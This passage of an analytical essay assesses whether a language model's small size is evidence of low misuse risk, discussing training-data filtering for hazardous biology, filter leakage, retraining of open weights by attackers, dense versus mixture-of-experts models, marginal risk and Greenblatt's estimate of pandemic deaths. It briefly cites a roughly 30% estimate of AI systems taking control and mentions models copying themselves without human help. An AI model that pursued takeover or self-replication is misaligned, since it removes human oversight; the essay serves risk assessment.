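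In both kinds of filtering, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models got larger. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, after removing fields such as cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They suggest that a very small model improves at any subject mainly by learning general patterns of language, which it can pick up from other text. A larger model also learns things found only in documents on that subject, so it loses more when those documents are missing.

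This partly supports the argument that a model's small size protects against misuse. If removing a field's documents makes little difference to a tiny model, the model had learned little from them. Roland and colleagues gave their larger models more text as well, so their results don't isolate the effect of size. Maiwald and colleagues gave every protein model the same amount of data, and their larger unfiltered models learned more from the viral proteins in it. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, scores for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and 0.071 for the filtered ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with laboratory results. On other proteins, both groups improved equally.

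The models for which documents make little difference are far smaller than most models people use. A model with 8 million parameters is nearly 900 times smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Anthropic didn't give its model's size, and the other experiments with language models used models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. None of these experiments is known to cover the range from 6.9 billion to 30 billion, which includes many of the most capable small models.

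### What a filter removes along with the hazard

Hazardous biology overlaps with useful biology, and a filter can't always separate them. Chen and colleagues found that making their filter stricter caused losses mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology. *Deep Ignorance* reports an average over four general tests, which could hide such a loss because biology makes up at most a small part of one of them.

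Glarou and Jaggi found that filtering medicine out of the training text of a 1-billion-parameter model raised its error by 1.27 units on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and 0.03 on general questions. The increase for biology, a neighbouring subject, was about a third of the increase for medicine. This may overstate the damage from filtering out hazardous knowledge, since medicine is a far larger part of biology than the sensitive subjects are. Their filter removed 20% of the training text, while the one in *Deep Ignorance* removed under 10% of documents.

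Deciding how much to remove is difficult. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an attempt to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology, while a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science, because they contain biology too. Filtering a commercial model's training data this strictly would make the model much less useful.

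Removing words and phrases instead of whole documents discards less useful text. Models can learn from short passages in otherwise unrelated text. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. A document filter has to discard the whole document to remove one such passage. For the same loss of medical ability, their finer filter reduced the model's ability in biology less than document filtering did, but still reduced it somewhat.

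### What a filter misses

Filters also let some hazardous documents through. Roland and colleagues simulated a severe case by labelling only half of their training data, so that the filter kept every unlabelled document. On the subjects the filter was supposed to remove, the resulting model did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. An alternative design directs what the model learns about each sensitive subject into a separate block of parameters, which the developer can delete before release. With the same labels missing, this design produced a model that did only as well on those subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training.

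Developers may not notice that a filter is missing hazardous documents. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on documents written by an AI model, and the one that scored highest gave disappointing results on real training data. When they used it as a second check, the filtered model scored slightly higher on hazard questions than an unfiltered one. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

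Hazardous documents that a filter misses could matter more for commercial models, which train on far more text. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 27 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. If hazardous documents are equally common in both datasets and the filter misses the same share, about 27 times as many get through. A fact that appears twice in the smaller filtered dataset would then appear about 54 times in the larger one, which could be often enough for a model to learn it.

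Even if a filter removes every hazardous fact from the training data, a model might still work out some of them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless training data. Many scientific facts follow from general principles that no developer would remove, so small models may be able to work out more of the missing facts as they get better at reasoning.

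Filtering also seems to work less well against unwanted behaviour than against unwanted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined other researchers' models, trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and found that they were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful behaviour than unfiltered models. They suggest that this is because precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents that a developer can remove, while a model needs no specialised knowledge to insult someone or agree to a harmful request. If so, filtering would do little to prevent fraud or disinformation.

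## Judging when small size is evidence of low risk

A small model may know little about a hazardous field, but a user can often supply what it lacks. Its small size lowers the risk of a particular misuse only if four conditions all hold:

1. The misuse needs long-tail facts.
2. The user can't find those facts or supply them to the model.
3. The developer didn't train the model heavily on that field.
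4. Nobody retrains the model on it later.

An assessor who is 80% sure of each of the four conditions, and treats them as independent, should be only 41% sure that all four hold. With 95% confidence in each, that rises to 81%.

### Checking the four conditions

To show that a misuse needs rare facts, specialists have to divide it into steps and find out where people get stuck. The best evidence would come from a trial with a harmless substitute task, in which only some participants receive the rare facts on paper. If both groups do equally well, a lack of facts wasn't what held people back. Often a misuse doesn't need rare facts, because an attacker may have several routes and has to find only one that avoids them. Hazardous facts also aren't always rare. For example, small models answered the sensitive questions withheld from the WMDP test about as well as the public ones.

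It is easier to test whether a user can find or supply the facts. An evaluator can give the same questions to the model alone, with a search engine, and with a folder of relevant papers. As a baseline, people should also look for the facts without AI. The condition that the user cannot get the facts is most likely to hold for unpublished know-how and least likely to hold for trained biologists, who may already have the papers.

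The best evidence of what a model was trained on is the developer's own records, backed by a quiz on the specific field with refusals switched off and several attempts at each question. Cutting the amount of text on a subject may not be enough to reduce the model's knowledge of it. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not cut. The biology scores showed no clear effect. Some developers also add specialised science on purpose. Reflection AI lists "STEM and other niche knowledge" among the data for a later stage of Beam's training.

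Because no evidence can show that nobody will retrain an open-weight model, an assessor has to assume that somebody will and estimate how much that person would gain. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources close to those of the model's original developer. This distinction is only somewhat reassuring, because one capable team can publish a modified model that ordinary users then download. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. But OpenAI didn't retrain the model on the hazardous documents it had filtered out, and it acknowledges that doing so might raise the scores further.

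A developer who has run all these tests hardly needs to argue from size, because the results show more directly what the model can do. Size is still a useful check on those results. A model with 1 billion parameters that fails a quiz on rare facts probably doesn't know them, but if a model with 400 billion parameters fails the same quiz, the evaluator should suspect refusals or filtered training data.

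### Two models that could both be called small

One hypothetical model is dense, meaning it uses all of its 8 billion parameters for every word. Another is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each word.

| | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 8 billion | 30 billion |
| Active parameters | 8 billion | 3 billion |
| Expected score on Li's factual questions | 39% | 48% |
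| File size at 4.25 bits per parameter | 4.3 gigabytes | 16 gigabytes |
| Top speed on a laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second | 24 tokens a second | 63 tokens a second |

The expected scores come from Li's line, on which the larger total adds 15.9 × log10(30 ÷ 8), or about 9 percentage points. The speeds are based on a computer having to read every active weight from memory to write each token. Real speeds would be somewhat lower.

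An assessor who used the active parameter count would rank the two models the wrong way round. With 3 billion parameters, Li's line predicts a score of 32% for the mixture-of-experts model, 7 points below the dense model instead of 9 above it. Each model's prediction is uncertain by about 8 points either way. If the errors are independent, there is roughly a 90% chance that the mixture-of-experts model recalls more than the dense model.

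It would probably reason better too. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) compares a dense 12-billion-parameter model with the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version. The mixture-of-experts model scored 82.3% on GPQA Diamond, against 78.8% for the dense model, and 88.3% on AIME 2026, a maths competition, against 77.5%. Its main disadvantage is that it needs more memory, taking up 16.2 gigabytes in compressed form, compared with 7.65 for the dense model.

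Google DeepMind uses another way of counting parameters for its smallest Gemma models. It lists one of them as having 4.5 billion "effective" parameters but 8 billion in total, because the effective count leaves out large tables of numbers that the model looks up for each token. A rule for models "under 5 billion parameters" would cover this model by its effective count but not by its total. Safety rules based on size should specify total parameters when they concern stored facts, and should not use either count as a measure of reasoning.

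### How the verdict changes with the setting

Suppose that a biological misuse needs three long-tail facts. Judging by how open models of similar sizes did on Li's tier 5 questions, the dense model might know about 8% of such facts and the mixture-of-experts model about 12%. If the facts are independent, these are the chances that each model has all three:

| Source of the facts | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
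|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 0.05% | 0.17% |
| Memory and a search that finds half of the missing facts | 16% | 18% |
| Memory and a search that finds 80% of them | 54% | 56% |

Without search or documents, both models almost always lack at least one of the facts. The mixture-of-experts model is three times as likely to have the full set, but its chance is only about 1 in 600. Under these conditions, small size is good evidence that a model can't supply all the facts needed for the misuse. This doesn't hold for every offline model, because a user can save the relevant papers first.

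With search, the two models do about equally well, and their size is weak evidence about the risk. The risk then depends mainly on how much better the model searches than the person would. Someone working alone who finds each fact half the time has a 12.5% chance of finding all three. The dense model's memory raises this only to 16%. If the model also searches better than the person, and finds 80% of the facts it doesn't remember, the chance rises to 54%, so nearly all of the uplift comes from search skill.

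Finding the facts doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though. Google DeepMind tested two Gemma 4 models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Search raised the score of the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from 8.7% to 17.2%, and that of the dense 31-billion-parameter model from 19.5% to 26.5%. The gap between them shrank only from 10.8 points to 9.3. The two models have similar total parameter counts and should store similar numbers of facts, so most of the gap probably comes from reasoning.

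Small size is not evidence of low risk for fraud in any setting, because fraud needs few rare facts. On a laptop, both models could produce text faster than 10 tokens a second, which would be enough for either of the text campaigns Puri simulated. The mixture-of-experts model is the better tool for bulk messages because it writes faster. A single label such as "low risk" would therefore mislead, and an assessor should give a separate verdict for each kind of misuse in each setting.

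### Comparing a model with what people already have

Recent assessments of open models rely mainly on comparisons with other models rather than on size. Reflection AI rated Beam's effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This means Beam doesn't materially expand the threats people face, or favour attackers over defenders, relative to comparable open-weight models. Meta made a similar argument for its 32-billion-parameter coding model. Google DeepMind's report on Gemma 4 doesn't cite the models' small size as a safeguard or give biology scores.

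The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term marginal risk for the risk that an open release adds to that of existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. A small model usually adds little marginal risk, because people can already download larger models that know more. But Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so their misuse risk is concentrated among well-resourced groups. Many more people can run a small model. According to Google DeepMind, the smallest Gemma 4 models run completely offline on phones.

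Models that work offline also particularly appeal to criminals because no company monitors their use. Puri notes that OpenAI has shut down accounts that used its models for cyberattacks. An assessor should therefore make the comparison separately for different users. For someone with only a laptop, the baseline is the best model that already runs on a laptop, together with ordinary web search. For someone who can rent data-centre hardware, the baseline is the best open model of any size.

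Small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If each new model adds 5% to the existing risk, no single release looks important, but after 20 releases the risk is 2.7 times its original level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls judging each open release against the previous one a "slippery slope". The *International AI Safety Report* makes the same objection, using the image of a frog in slowly heating water.

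Comparing a new model with existing ones also doesn't show how dangerous the existing ones are. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that leading open and closed models scored close together on OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge, and that the best were within five points of its estimate of expert performance. Another model with the same score would add little risk, even if all of them were already close to a dangerous level.

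One remedy is to keep a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the internet before capable language models existed. OpenAI recommends that developers consider absolute risk as well as added risk, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold. But withholding a new model does not remove the old ones, so comparing it with current models is a better way to judge whether withholding it would prevent anything. The fixed baseline is more useful for deciding whether society needs other protections, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

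### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

Comparing a model with others gives no reason for reassurance if it is the first open model to reach a dangerous level. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that releasing open models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons would cause about 100,000 extra deaths a year on average. He stressed that the figure is very uncertain.

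In most years there would be no such deaths. The average comes mainly from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt takes to have killed around 30 million people. An extra 0.1% chance of such a pandemic each year adds 30,000 expected deaths, and an extra 0.33% adds 100,000. He puts the increase at somewhat more than 0.1%. The risk of deadlier pandemics, or of one attack inspiring others, raises the average further.

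If each life is valued at 1 million to 10 million dollars, 100,000 deaths a year cost between 100 billion and 1 trillion dollars. Greenblatt doubts that the everyday benefits of open weights are that large, since people could still use the same models through a company's website. Considered alone, this is a strong case for withholding the weights of any model above that level of capability.

The estimate assumes that, without the release, nobody would publish such a model and the closed ones would have good safeguards. If a similar open model is already available, releasing another adds far fewer deaths. The estimate also assumes that at least a few slightly competent people would try to cause a pandemic, and that DNA screening and other defences remain weak.

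Greenblatt thinks the benefit of these releases probably outweighs the deaths, though he calls this uncertain. He puts the chance of AI systems taking control from humans at roughly 30%, and thinks open models reduce it by helping outside researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. He doesn't conclude that people worried about AI should campaign against the releases, but he won't promote them either. He expects open release to become harmful overall once models can greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help. Until then, he wants developers to test for biological risk and at least filter virology out of the training data.

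Critics argue that very few people may want to start a pandemic, since terrorists already neglect many cheap ways to cause mass harm. Greenblatt accepts that this reduces the risk, but replies that a handful of attempts is enough when a single success could kill millions. In the laboratory trial with beginners, AI didn't clearly help them complete the core tasks. This suggests that the models of mid-2025 were below the level Greenblatt describes, although the trial was too small to rule out a large effect.

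One critic observed that safety researchers outside the large companies mostly work with open models of about 8 to 32 billion parameters. If so, withholding only the largest models would do little harm to safety research. Small models would reach a dangerous level of capability later, and developers would lose fewer customers by filtering virology out of them, because customers who need that knowledge tend to choose a larger model anyway. This is a reasonable argument for treating small models differently for a time, but it holds only while they remain below the dangerous level.

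Small size would have to reduce risk by a large factor to make a model low-risk. By Greenblatt's figures, a small model that added one-tenth as much risk as the models he describes would still cause 10,000 expected deaths a year. Without search, the invented dense model would have all three rare facts about 1,700 times less often than GPT-5.5. With a search that finds 80% of missing facts, the difference falls to about 1.8 times. If those facts were the only obstacle, small size would reduce expected deaths by more than 99.9% without search, but by less than half with it.

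### How long a verdict lasts

The claim that a model of a given size lacks rare facts becomes outdated slowly. In Li's data, a year of progress added less than 2 points to factual recall at a fixed size. The claim that such a model reasons too poorly to use the facts it is given could become outdated much sooner. If reasoning density keeps doubling every 3.5 months, a new 8-billion-parameter model will reason as well as today's 120-billion-parameter models in about 14 months. At half that pace, it would take a little over two years.

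The Gemma family has already made a jump of this kind. Google DeepMind reports that its smallest Gemma 4 model, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, roughly matches the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model. The small model scored higher on AIME 2026 (37.5% against 20.8%) but lower on MMLU-Pro, which requires more knowledge (60.0% against 67.6%). It overtook the older model in reasoning but apparently not in knowledge. Part of the improvement comes from a new reasoning mode.

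Devices are also becoming able to run larger models. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 19.2 gigabytes when compressed, so it fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Puri's data also show the chips in ordinary laptops getting steadily faster. On Li's line, each doubling of the parameters that fit on a device adds about 5 points. The models that fit on a laptop therefore become more knowledgeable every few years, even if models of a fixed size don't learn more facts.

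A risk assessment of a model that is already public can also become outdated, even though the model's weights stay the same. Someone may connect it to a better search tool, publish a missing document or release a retrained copy. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a model's training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release changes materially. Users of open-weight models make many of these changes without telling the developer.

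Before release, a developer should ask whether a low-risk verdict would still hold after tools have improved for a year or two. The developer can test this by giving evaluators stronger search software than most users have today, along with the documents a specialist would supply. Assessors can also put a review date on any conclusion that a class of small models is low risk. At the measured rate, reasoning density would roughly triple even within a six-month review interval.
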